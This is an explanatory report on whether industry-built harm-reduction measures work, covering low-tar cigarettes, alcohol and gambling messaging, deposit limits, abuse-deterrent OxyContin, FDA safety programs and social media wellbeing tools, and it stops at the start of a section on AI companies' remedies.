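Cigarette companies lowered the machine reading mainly by putting one or more rings of tiny holes in the filter, usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end. Air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke. In the most heavily ventilated of 32 American brands tested, 83% of each puff was air from the holes. Smokers easily cover the holes with their lips or fingers, which the machine does not do. They also take larger, faster and more frequent puffs, which draw in more smoke. Through these adjustments, called compensation, smokers get their usual nicotine, and because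 smoke carries tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, they get their usual tar as well.

Some cigarette brands with the lowest official nicotine rating, 0.1 milligrams, contained between 8.7 and 11.2 milligrams in the tobacco itself, close to the American average of 10.2, so smokers could still extract plenty. Other design changes also lowered the machine's readings. A longer paper wrap around the filter, for example, made the machine stop sooner and leave tobacco that a person could still smoke.

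The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), usually called Monograph 13, reports that the average tar rating of American cigarettes, weighted by sales, fell from 21.6 to 12 milligrams between 1968 and 1997, while smokers' actual intake appears to have changed little. It also found that smokers who chose to switch to low-tar brands seemed to compensate completely for the lost nicotine. Smokers' blood levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, had little or no relation to their brand's tar rating.

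The evidence on disease conflicted. Studies that compared groups of smokers had repeatedly found less lung cancer among those who used filtered or low-tar brands. Yet national lung cancer deaths kept rising as these brands took over the market. Deaths peaked among white men only in 1990 and were still rising among women when the monograph came out. The American Cancer Society ran two large studies more than 20 years apart, and smokers in the later one had a higher risk of lung cancer even though their cigarettes had much lower tar ratings. The difference remained after adjustment for how many cigarettes they smoked and for how long.

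The National Cancer Institute gave two reasons to distrust comparisons between smokers of low-tar brands and other smokers. People who chose low-tar brands were often worried about their health, so they may have been more likely to quit later. Many of the studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which hides the harm if switching leads people to smoke more. The institute concluded that the evidence did not show that fifty years of changes to cigarette design had benefited public health. Marketing may have increased the harm, because companies aimed "light" brands at people who were thinking of quitting.

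Tobacco companies had known since at least 1961 that smokers compensate for lower-nicotine cigarettes by smoking them more intensely. They found that smokers abandoned cigarettes that actually delivered less nicotine, so they designed ones that measured low in machine tests but still gave smokers a full dose. By 1975 an internal test had shown that smokers got the same amount of tar and nicotine from light and regular cigarettes.

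A remedy can therefore pass the test it was designed for without protecting the people who use it. The risk is greatest when the maker knows the test in advance and people use the product differently from how it is tested. A bad measure can also stay in use long after its flaws are known. Ventilated filters are still a key way to meet the European Union's caps on tar, according to *Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs* (2025).

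### "Drink responsibly"

Alcohol companies have relied mostly on remedies that try to change people's behaviour, such as "responsible drinking" advertisements, school materials and campaigns against drink-driving. They run some of these themselves and others through organisations they fund together, such as DrinkWise in Australia. Mialon and McCambridge (2018), in *Alcohol industry corporate social responsibility initiatives and harmful drinking*, searched seven databases and found 21 peer-reviewed studies of such programs, but no robust evidence that the programs reduced harmful drinking.

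One reason is that the industry seldom measured whether its activities reduced harm. In one of the 21 studies, Esser and colleagues examined 266 industry activities against drink-driving. The industry reported an evaluation for more than a third of them. Only 3% of those evaluations, about three, measured whether the activity reduced drink-driving, and none was rigorous. Fewer than 1% of the activities were of a kind that research has found effective.

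Smith and colleagues showed "responsible drinking" television advertisements from two American beer companies to 326 teenagers and young adults. The viewers interpreted the same advertisement differently and often thought it glamorised drinking. In Australia, heavy drinkers liked a DrinkWise advertisement called "How to Drink Properly", but they didn't recognise themselves in the heavy drinkers it portrayed, so they saw no need to drink less.

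Company advice on responsible use is often too vague to test. Alcohol companies in Uganda promoted responsible drinking on social media while calling it "largely a subjective matter", according to *Corporate social responsibility, policy framing and strategic marketing* (2024). If a company never says how much is too much, nobody can check whether people follow its advice.

This evidence does not prove that the programs fail. About half of the 21 studies give too little detail about their methods to be judged, and McCambridge co-wrote two of the studies. Mialon and McCambridge's review also left out changes to the drinks, such as a lower alcohol content, so it has little bearing on the best-known British effort. Under the government's Responsibility Deal, drinks companies pledged to take a billion units of alcohol out of the market, largely by selling weaker drinks. Weaker drinks could in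 principle reduce harm more than slogans, because they also reach people who ignore advice, although drinkers might compensate as smokers did.

### Safer-gambling messages

Researchers have tested gambling remedies much more rigorously, partly because they can watch people bet. Four of the largest gambling companies in the British market, including William Hill and Paddy Power, set up the Senet Group in 2014 in response to public concern about gambling and its advertising. The group's main campaign used the slogan "When the fun stops, stop" (*When the Fun Stops, Stop*, 2021).

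Newall and his colleagues (2020) ran three randomised experiments in which some people saw the slogan while they gambled and others saw no message. They measured whether people gambled at all, whether they staked everything and, if they bet only some of their money, what share they bet. No version of the slogan reduced gambling. The strongest effect in each experiment was towards more gambling, but only the one in the second experiment was statistically credible, where people who saw a version of the slogan bet a larger share of their money.

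With so many comparisons, one such result could easily arise by chance. The experiments give good reason to doubt that the slogan restrains people as they bet, and only weak reason to think it encourages them. They can't rule out an effect that develops over months. Academic funders paid for the research, published as *Impact of the "when the fun stops, stop" safer gambling message* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2022).

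Evidence that some industry messages backfire is stronger for video. Campbell, Mawby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Safer Gambling Video Advertising*, randomly assigned 4,013 British adults to watch one of five safer-gambling videos or a video on an unrelated topic. Immediately afterwards, a pop-up offered a free bet in a simulated betting app, and the researchers counted how many people clicked.

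| Video | Made by | Clicked on the first pop-up | Odds ratio against the control group (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic (control) | – | 6% | – |
| "Top tips for positive play" | William Hill | 18% | 3.52 (2.43 to 5.20) |
| "Made to play safely" | 888 | 15% | 2.77 (1.90 to 4.13) |
| "Take time to think" | Betting and Gaming Council, the trade body | 6% | 0.97 (0.61 to 1.55) |
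| "Play at your best" | Betfair | 4% | 0.68 (0.41 to 1.12) |
| "Magnets" | GambleAware, a charity | 3% | 0.52 (0.30 to 0.89) |

Hardly any of the extra clickers were looking for the safety tools that some videos recommended. Of the 443 people who entered the app, 89% chose the free bet and 1% opened the safer-gambling tools. Viewers of the 888 video were also the most likely to agree that their video suggested gambling was harmless fun (45%) and that it made them want to gamble (25%). At least two of these videos apparently worked as advertisements.

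The effect was smaller when a second pop-up was included. Everyone who closed the first pop-up saw another after one more video, and 4% of the control group clicked on it, compared with 1% of those who had watched the William Hill or 888 videos. Over both pop-ups, 10% of the control group clicked, compared with 19% for William Hill and 16% for 888. The bets were simulated, and the researchers chose some videos because they seemed likely to backfire, so the results don't describe industry videos in general. GambleAware also had a conflict of interest, though a smaller one, because the charity commissioned a trial that compared its own video with its rivals'. Its video was the only one that did significantly better than no message.

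### Voluntary and mandatory limits

A deposit limit requires more of a gambler than a slogan does. The gambler decides in a calm moment how much to pay in, and the website refuses any deposit above that amount. It is the nearest gambling equivalent of a time limit on an app. Few gamblers set a limit without being prompted. At one betting website, 567 of 47,134 customers (1.2%) set one.

*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) tested whether prompting customers to set a deposit limit would reduce their gambling intensity. A publicly governed gambling company from the Åland Islands, an autonomous region of Finland, randomly assigned new customers to be prompted at registration, just before their first deposit or just after it. A control group saw no prompt but could find the tool on a profile page. For 90 days, the researchers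 followed 4,328 people who mainly played online slot games.

The prompt made players much more likely to set a limit. In the control group, 6.5% set one, compared with 45% of those who saw the prompt at registration, 39% of those who saw it before depositing and 22% of those who saw it after depositing. But the groups were equally likely to lose money overall and lost similar amounts, and the same was true among the most active 10% of players.

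The design of the limit helps explain why. Customers could choose any amount, and one in 20 of those who set a weekly limit at registration chose €500 or more. When a deposit exceeded the limit, the website refused it and invited the customer to click to change the limit. Increases took effect after seven days, but 29% to 41% of limit-setters, depending on the group, raised or removed their limit within the 90 days. Many others had little gambling to cut, because the typical customer gambled on only three days. The trial also followed people on only one website, so it could not detect gambling elsewhere.

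The trial also shows how a company's own figures could mislead. Among customers who saw the prompt at registration and lost money, those who set a limit and left it alone lost significantly less than those who set none. A company could publish that comparison as proof that limits work, even though cautious people may be more willing to set a limit and keep to it. The random assignment showed that the prompt itself made no difference. In the control group, people who sought out the tool on their own lost more than those who didn't, perhaps because they already had a problem.

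Customers can't opt out of a mandatory limit, but it has to be low enough to affect their gambling. The betting company bwin capped its customers' deposits, and Broda, LaPlante and colleagues (2008), in *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling*, examined two years of records from 47,000 of them. Only 160 people, or 0.3%, exceeded the cap. They bet more often and in larger amounts than the others, so the cap did affect heavy gamblers, but their betting became slightly worse after they exceeded it.

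Norway's state-owned operator, Norsk Tipping, went further and introduced a monthly limit on each customer's total losses. Auer, Reiestad and Griffiths surveyed 2,352 of its online customers, and four-fifths had a positive attitude to the limit. Very few said they had gambled with other operators after reaching it. A literature review by Delfabbro and King concluded from the Norwegian evidence that mandatory limits might be the only effective kind, but warned that high-risk gamblers might move to less regulated sites. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* summarises both studies.

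The survey measured attitudes and relied on customers' self-reports, so it can't show that gambling harm fell in Norway. A binding loss limit does prevent customers from losing more than the limit with that operator, but how much they lose elsewhere is an open question.

### The pill that was harder to crush

Opioids are the clearest example of what can happen when a remedy built into the product reaches everyone. Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1996. Each pill held a high dose of the opioid oxycodone and released it over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed the pill could get the whole dose at once by snorting or injecting it. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original and replaced it with a pill that was hard to crush or dissolve. By December 2011 the new version made up 99% of the OxyContin that pharmacies dispensed, far above the uptake of any optional tool.

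The new pill reduced misuse of OxyContin, as its designers intended. In a national survey, misuse fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. But heroin deaths, which had been fairly stable for a decade, more than tripled over the same period, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) investigated whether the new pill had caused the increase.

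Because the whole country switched to the new OxyContin pill at once, researchers compared states. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common, and they did. Before 2010, heroin deaths had followed nearly the same course in high-misuse and low-misuse states, and they began to diverge the year after the switch. For each percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. By extrapolation, the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The researchers found no net effect on total overdose deaths, because the pill's effects on heroin deaths and on deaths from other opioids largely cancelled out.

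Critics have objected that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues acknowledged that deaths had risen slightly from 2007, but a gradual rise can't explain the sharp break in 2010. They also found that misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general did not. Their result held when they left out Florida, which was closing down clinics that sold opioids freely. In an earlier survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had turned to heroin.

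This is strong evidence of substitution, though the 80% figure depends on applying differences between states to the whole country. The study could also miss a slower benefit, because a pill that is hard to crush may keep some people from ever becoming addicted, and the effect on deaths would take years to appear. Other evidence is mixed. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (2025) notes that snorting and injecting of OxyContin fell, as did calls to poison centres. But it adds that most opioid deaths in Canada did not involve crushing or injecting pills, which limits what such a pill could achieve there.

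The effect of an older remedy is similarly uncertain. In 1982 the maker of the painkiller Talwin added naloxone, a drug that blocked the high when people injected the mixture. Misuse fell steeply, but heroin was also becoming cheaper and easier to get, and nobody has established how much of the fall the new formula caused.

The newest evidence on Purdue's timing comes from *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 80 internal documents released through lawsuits. In January 2004 a court ruled that Purdue could not enforce several OxyContin patents, which opened the way to a cheaper generic version. Purdue then hired the consulting firm McKinsey, which recommended cutting most research but saw promise in an "abuse-resistant" OxyContin, projecting peak American sales of about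 $2.9 billion a year. A year later a McKinsey consultant warned in an email that the new pill wouldn't keep generics out unless regulators required all oxycodone to resist abuse.

Purdue won its patent case on appeal in 2006 and slowed its work on a pill that was hard to crush, then resumed it when federal oversight tightened. In Canada it kept selling the old pill until 2012, when its patents there expired. The archive is incomplete, and DiMario and colleagues accept that they can't rule out other explanations. They also found that some independent scientists saw promise in such pills. Still, the sequence is consistent with Purdue releasing a safer product when that suited its market position. The delay may have mattered a great deal, because releasing the new pill in 2004, before so many people had become dependent, would probably have driven fewer of them to heroin.

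### Safety programs that manufacturers had to run

Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require drug makers to run safety programs for risky medicines. The simplest consist of leaflets and letters to doctors. Stricter ones require doctors to train, pharmacies to register or patients to get tested before anyone can dispense the drug. In May 2023, 63 drugs or drug classes had such programs, 59 of them the stricter kind, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (2023).

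One of the better evaluations concerns fast-acting fentanyl products, which patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA had approved them only for cancer patients who were already used to strong opioids. From March 2012, doctors and pharmacists had to complete training, patients had to sign an agreement, and distributors could supply only registered pharmacies. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019) tracked prescriptions through Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled Americans, in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl*.

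Fentanyl prescribing dropped by 26.7% when the program began. Overall opioid prescribing did not drop then, so the program is the most likely cause. About a year later, fentanyl prescriptions started to rise again, and they returned to their earlier level even though fewer doctors were writing them.

The program had a more lasting effect on prescribing to patients with no known tolerance to opioids, for whom fentanyl is especially risky. Before it began, these patients received 30% of first prescriptions. That share fell by about a fifth at once and kept falling by roughly 2% a month. But most prescriptions, 72%, went to people without a cancer diagnosis, and the main analysis found no clear change in that share. The study counted prescriptions, not overdoses, so it can't show how many people the program saved from harm.

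Regulators often lack even this much evidence. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* (2022) reports that in 2013 the health department's inspector general questioned whether the FDA could tell if the programs were meeting their goals.

### What separated the better results from the worse

The clearest difference is whether people could decline the remedy. A drinker can ignore a slogan, and a gambler could click to raise a deposit limit, but pharmacies no longer stocked the old OxyContin, and doctors who skipped the fentanyl training could not prescribe the drug. Both opioid remedies changed the behaviour they were aimed at, although neither has been shown to reduce total deaths. The comparison is rough because the harms differ so much and regulators intervene most where the danger is greatest. The deposit-limit trial supports the same pattern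 within a single industry, where getting seven times as many people to accept a weak limit made no difference to their losses.

Changing the product did not always reduce harm. By 2001 filtered cigarettes made up 97% of American sales, but smokers could undo the change by blocking the filters' air holes with their lips and fingers. The new OxyContin was much harder to tamper with, so some users switched to more dangerous drugs. In both cases people still wanted the drug as much as before. A retrained chatbot could fail in similar ways if users who are attached to it reword their requests until it complies, or switch to a competitor's chatbot with weaker safeguards.

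Who measured a remedy's effects, and what they measured, also mattered. Cigarette companies had evidence that light cigarettes delivered as much tar as regular ones, but kept selling them as low in tar. Health officials had nothing to sell, but they still endorsed low-tar cigarettes for years based on a machine reading. The company from the Åland Islands allowed a better test than most by randomly assigning its own customers and giving outside researchers their account records. The researchers reported that the prompt had not reduced losses.

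## Did social media companies' wellbeing tools reduce harm?

No public evidence shows that these tools reduced harm. Instagram's break reminder reached very few teenagers. TikTok's time prompt reached far more but barely reduced their time on the app. In 2025, outside researchers tested 47 of Instagram's safety features and found that most were no longer available or were easy to get around.

Much of this evidence comes from lawsuits. The TikTok figures come from a state's complaint, so the state's lawyers chose which internal documents to quote. The figures for Instagram's break reminder come from court testimony and exhibits. The test of the 47 features comes from a published report, but campaign groups helped produce it.

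Researchers also disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft discussion paper from two research centres at the Harvard Kennedy School, cites work at Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere that found little evidence of a link between social media use and mental health. The US Surgeon General warned of the dangers in 2023, but listed gaps in the evidence and asked companies to share their data. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, says its own research found no clear link between teenagers' social media use and poor wellbeing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in landmark trial*. Even if the link is weak on average, a minority of teenagers could still be seriously harmed. But the companies mostly measured time spent on their apps, and a weak link would mean that a fall in time doesn't prove a fall in harm.

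### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok showed teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of use in a day. The prompt was on by default, so it avoided the low uptake that weakens most optional tools. But teenagers could keep using the app after seeing it, and many evidently did, since their average use stayed well above an hour.

The evidence comes from a lawsuit that Kentucky's attorney general filed in October 2024, after 14 attorneys general had investigated TikTok for more than two years. The complaint's confidential passages were so poorly redacted that Kentucky Public Radio could recover them by copying and pasting the text. A judge then sealed the complaint, but *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) described the passages.

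In TikTok's own tests, the time teenagers spent on the app fell 1.4% with the tool, from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. According to the complaint, TikTok did not revisit the issue. It measured the tool's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", so the tool could succeed without reducing teenagers' use of the app. A project manager said, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention.

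TikTok also showed videos that urged people to stop scrolling. One executive called them "useful in a good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective". The videos depend on viewers being able to stop themselves, but another internal document said that minors, unlike young adults, do not have the executive function to control their screen time.

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He said the company had voluntarily introduced default time limits and parental controls, and that it removes users it suspects are too young.

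His objection somewhat weakens the quotations as evidence, because a project manager may have been describing one team's goal, and outsiders can't read the rest of the conversation. It weakens the test result less, because TikTok could put that in context by publishing the whole test. But Allyn and colleagues don't report how many teenagers took part or whether TikTok compared them with others who had no prompt. The average drop of 1.5 minutes could also reflect a larger effect on a few people. Average use would have fallen by the same amount if one teenager in 20 had stopped half an hour earlier and the rest had changed nothing.

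### How many teenagers used "Take a Break"?

Instagram launched "Take a Break" in December 2021. Users who turned it on got a suggestion to pause for 10 minutes once a session passed a set length. The feature became a central piece of evidence in August 2026, when four of the 29 states that had sued Meta took the company to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. Meta settled with the states mid-trial, so the jury never reached a verdict.

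George Volichenko, a data scientist, worked on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, and one of his early tasks was to find out how many teenagers used the opt-in feature. He told the jury that the share was almost negligible, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave a higher figure but agreed that uptake was low. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reported another figure, from an internal document that the states presented.

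| Figure | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | Teenagers who kept the feature on, out of those who turned it on in early tests | Mosseri's blog post, December 2021 |
| Low single digits | Teenagers who used it before it became the default | Mosseri's testimony |
| 1.8% | Teenagers who used it at one point | Internal Meta document |
| About 0.2% | Weekly teenage users who took up the features against excessive use | Volichenko's testimony |
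| Under 0.165% | Teenagers who turned it on and then took the break | Volichenko's team |

The lower figures may differ because some count everyone who had the feature on and others count only those who acted on it. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less* that the 90% figure is compatible with all the lower figures because it describes only the few who turned the feature on. But a parent who read the blog post could easily have concluded that the feature was popular. Mosseri agreed in court that parents had no way of knowing how few teenagers would use it, and that Meta had never disclosed the figure.

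Such low uptake limits what the optional version could achieve. If 1.8% of teenagers used it and they were typical, removing all their harm from overuse would have prevented 1.8% of the total harm. Reducing their harm by 30% would have prevented about 0.5% of the total, or 0.06% with Volichenko's uptake of 0.2%.

The feature could have prevented more harm if the teenagers who turned it on were the ones in most trouble. If they suffered five times the average harm, a perfect tool used by 1.8% of teenagers would have prevented 9% of the total. Even so, a tool with such low uptake has to help each user far more to match a weak tool that reaches everybody. If the 1.8% spent a typical amount of time on the app, they would have had to cut it by more than three-quarters to lower average use by 1.4%, as TikTok's prompt did.

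### Why Instagram left it off

Volichenko's team proposed turning the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers, because people are far more likely to use a feature that is on by default, but the team didn't get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he testified, according to ABC7's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). Those metrics measure how long and how often people use Meta's products. He described a lot of fear that a default safety feature would greatly reduce them, and that several levels of management would then have to explain the declines to their superiors.

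He also said he was told that the wellbeing team existed primarily to protect the company in upcoming lawsuits, and that everything he saw there tended to support this. This is one former employee's account, and he told the jury he had left because he felt the company at large didn't share his values. But his testimony about the rejected proposal is consistent with the company's decision to leave the feature off by default for nearly three years.

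The managers' fear suggests they expected a default reminder to reduce use. They may have overestimated its effect, since TikTok's default prompt achieved little. Similarly, in the deposit-limit trial in the Åland Islands, prompts led many more gamblers to set a limit but did not reduce their losses. Instagram could have found out by turning the reminder on for a random sample of teenagers and comparing them with the rest.

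Mosseri told the court that the feature "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that he wished the company had fixed it sooner. He denied that Instagram had stalled. The Jerusalem Post reported him as saying that "most teens didn't want it" and that the company had gone ahead anyway. He also objected to the focus on one feature among many, saying there are "no silver bullets" and the company has to do many things that add up.

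Teenagers' reluctance to use a tool is a reasonable argument against forcing it on them, but low uptake is poor evidence that they are reluctant, because many may never have come across the setting. In the Åland trial, far fewer gamblers set a limit when they had to find the tool themselves than when a prompt offered it.

Mosseri's argument that many small measures add up is sound in principle, but at this level of uptake it would take many tools to reach a large share of teenagers. Ten tools, each used by a different 1.8% of teenagers, would reach 18%. In practice the total would probably be lower, since the same careful families are likely to use several.

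Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta and now a critic of the company, testified that Take a Break was "designed to fail" (AFP, *Meta safety tools 'designed to fail', former employee tells landmark US trial*, 2026). He blamed a company culture that made wellbeing features "practically impossible to deliver" (NPR, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, said it was beyond dispute that the company had recognised that people can struggle with social media and had tried to build tools to help.

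Volichenko's testimony supports the claim that Meta had evidence of very low uptake and turned down a change likely to raise it because the company expected the change to reduce engagement. It does not show that Meta wanted the feature to go unused, as "designed to fail" implies.

The states also questioned whether Instagram's leaders saw the full evidence. In internal messages read in court, product designers wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised them to limit the data in a presentation about harmful content, to reduce Mosseri's "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he was unaware of the exchange and had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, acknowledged that data had been removed from a slide showing that teenagers saw more harmful content than adults, according to The News International's *Instagram CEO says few teens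 used ‘Take a Break’ safety feature* (2026). The figures still appeared elsewhere in the presentation.

One of the best arguments for letting a company build its own remedies is that it knows its users better than anyone else does. That argument is weaker if staff withhold some of what they know from the company's decision-makers.

Meta made the break reminder the default for teenagers in September 2024, and Mosseri argued that this made the earlier figures "entirely moot". Jason Slothouber, the lawyer for Colorado who questioned him, noted that the states had already sued by then. The timing is consistent with legal pressure having led to the change, but doesn't prove it. The change also resolves only the question of uptake, because nearly all teenagers may still dismiss the reminder.

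### The outside test of Instagram's Teen Accounts

The new default was part of Teen Accounts, a package of settings that Instagram began applying to all teenagers automatically. The accounts are private unless the teenager changes the setting, and they restrict who can message the user. They also mute notifications overnight and show a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes of use each day. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings.

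In September 2025, Béjar, the computer scientist Laura Edelson and others published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a test of whether Instagram's safety features did what Meta had said they would. They started with Meta's list of 53 safety announcements and tested 47, leaving out two that posed methodological problems and four that weren't mainly about safety.

The testers created accounts for imaginary teenagers, supervising parents, and adults or teenagers trying to reach a victim. The teenagers' accounts kept the default settings, as if a parent had just handed over a new phone. For each feature, the testers wrote a scenario that specified what each account would do and how Instagram should respond. Some scenarios involved ordinary use. In others, a teenager or a stranger tried to get around a restriction. Béjar ran the first tests in March 2025, and Edelson's research group, Cybersecurity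 for Democracy, worked with him on a second round in June and July. The testers recorded their screens throughout.

| Rating | Meaning | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or easy to get around in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Worked, but with serious limitations | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Worked as described | 8 (17%) |

Nine of the red features appeared to have been discontinued. According to the report, another 20 were easy to evade, which leaves one red rating unaccounted for.

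Some features failed even when testers didn't try to evade them. In *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Béjar said he sent a test account a message that insulted the recipient and told them to kill themselves, and none of the anti-bullying features hid it or warned him. Instagram had blocked a hashtag connected with eating disorders, but when the testers typed only part of it, the search box suggested alternatives that led to similar content. All eight features meant to limit sensitive content got a red rating.

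Five of the seven time-related features were rated red and two green. The testers used Instagram late at night for more than 10 minutes without receiving the promised "Nighttime Nudges". To reduce notifications, they had to go through 50 switches on 10 screens. They also couldn't find Take a Break, either as a prompt or in the settings, less than a year after Meta had supposedly made it the default. Mosseri may have meant the 60-minute notification in Teen Accounts, which does a similar job. The testers found that a teenager could snooze that reminder for the rest of the day.

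The headline figures somewhat understate how well the features worked. Including those rated yellow, which reduced harm without preventing it, 17 of the 47 features (36%) offered at least some protection. A restriction that a determined teenager can evade in three minutes may still protect one who doesn't try. The count also gives every announcement equal weight, although a working limit on messages from strangers probably matters more than several minor settings. The testers acknowledged that, because they used their own accounts, they couldn't measure how often real teenagers came to harm.

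Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative" and said it misstated how the tools work and how millions of parents and teenagers use them, according to *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. The company emphasised that Teen Accounts apply protections automatically.

Some of the people behind the report favoured regulation. Béjar told Hendrix that he had brought in two campaign groups, Fairplay in the United States and the Molly Rose Foundation in Britain, because he believed only regulation would improve matters. The foundation's chair, Ian Russell, co-wrote the foreword. His daughter Molly died at 14 after seeing large amounts of self-harm content on Instagram. The report calls for new laws in both countries, but Cybersecurity for Democracy did not contribute to that section and does not endorse legislation.

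These commitments could have affected which scenarios the testers chose and how strictly they graded. They are less likely to have affected whether a warning appeared on a screen, which others can check in the recordings. Meta appears to have fixed at least one problem after the testing revealed it, though the testing may not have been the reason. In March 2025 the testers found that adults could message teenagers who didn't follow them, which Meta had said was impossible.

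In a survey that Meta commissioned from the polling company Ipsos, 94% of American parents said Teen Accounts were helpful for parents. The survey measured parents' opinions, and parents can't easily tell whether a filter is working. When the testers linked a parent's account to a teenager's, the parent's overview gave no sign that Instagram had recommended violent and self-harm content to the teenager.

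### Does parental supervision help?

Meta had also studied parental supervision in a survey with the University of Chicago called Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends). It covered about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. Meta didn't publish the survey, and the results became public through lawsuits in New Mexico and Los Angeles. One in three teenagers and one in ten parents reported compulsive use of Meta's platforms, according to Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*.

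The survey found no link between parental monitoring and how much attention teenagers paid to their own use or how well they could regulate it. A survey of this kind can't establish that supervision and controls such as time limits had little impact, because parents may supervise more closely when they already see a problem. The American Bazaar nevertheless reported the finding as evidence of little impact.

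Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, told the New Mexico jury that the researchers had found that teenagers who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents who were trying to make them stop. Suppose supervision cuts a teenager's use by half an hour a day, but parents step in only when use is half an hour above average. Supervised and unsupervised teenagers would then spend the same time online, and a survey would show no link between supervision and use even though supervision worked.

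The survey is evidence against the idea that teenagers overuse social media mainly because their parents pay no attention. It also gives companies no grounds for claiming that supervision works. To test whether it does, Meta could invite a random half of families to set up its parental controls, then compare all the invited families, including those who ignored the invitation, with the rest.

Lembke charged New Mexico $1,000 an hour for her expert testimony, so her summary deserves the same caution as Meta's. Huanqiu (2026) reported that Meta's lawyers in the Los Angeles case stressed that the project measured teenagers' own feelings and did not diagnose addiction. Mosseri said he wasn't familiar with the project's details, although a document indicated that he had approved it. Teenagers who had been through traumatic events were also more likely to report problems with their use. Family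 difficulties could lead to both heavier use and a different style of parenting, which makes the effect of supervision even harder to isolate.

### Hiding the like counts

Instagram came closer to testing a real change to the product with Project Daisy, which it announced in November 2019. The prototype hid a post's like count from everyone except the person who had posted it. The aim was to relieve teenagers' anxiety about how many likes they got, although according to internal documents the project would also signal that the company "cares about wellbeing". *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* reconstructs the project from those documents, which the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021.

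In the Instagram test, users cared less about likes and reported "positive impacts on themselves, and on others", but disliked finding it harder to spot popular posts. Engagement fell significantly among teenagers and among users overall. Revenue fell by 1.0%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, and clicks on advertisements fell by 0.9%.

Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching the change on Instagram, but called the decision "a judgment call" because their findings didn't strongly support it. One of their arguments for launching was the very positive response from policymakers, journalists and academics. They recommended dropping the change on Facebook, where older users cared little about likes, although teenagers, who made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, had reported similar benefits.

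Instagram planned to launch the feature in March 2020 but didn't. A later internal document discussed whether to launch it tentatively, with more research and some adjustments, or block it because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021 with hiding switched off by default, so a remedy that began as a change to the product now depended on users turning it on.

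Instagram had a reasonable case for letting people choose whether to hide like counts. It said that some people found hidden counts beneficial and others found them annoying, and the test results supported both claims. But that doesn't explain why it left the counts visible by default. It could have hidden them, at least for teenagers, and let anyone who missed them turn them back on.

The discussion paper argues that the company put its commercial interests first. The documents partly support this. They show managers considering whether lost revenue should block the launch, but they don't establish what the final decision was based on. They also don't show that hiding the counts would have made teenagers healthier. The test relied on users' reports of their own experience, and the researchers' doubts about the evidence may have been sincere.

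Even a small commercial loss can hold up a remedy. A 1% fall in revenue is close to the 1.4% fall in use that followed TikTok's prompt, which came to 90 seconds a day for the average teenager. When Béjar, Edelson and their colleagues tried the hidden-likes feature in 2025, they found that teenagers could not hide the counts on all their posts by default. They had to publish each post first and then hide its count in that post's settings.

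## What remedies have AI companies built, and what do they report about them?

AI companies have retrained their models, added break reminders and parental controls, built software to detect users in danger and, in a few cases, removed features for minors. OpenAI has published detailed figures on some of its remedies. These figures are good evidence that ChatGPT now answers distressed users differently and, by the company's own standard, better, but they don't show whether fewer users come to harm.

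### Retraining the model

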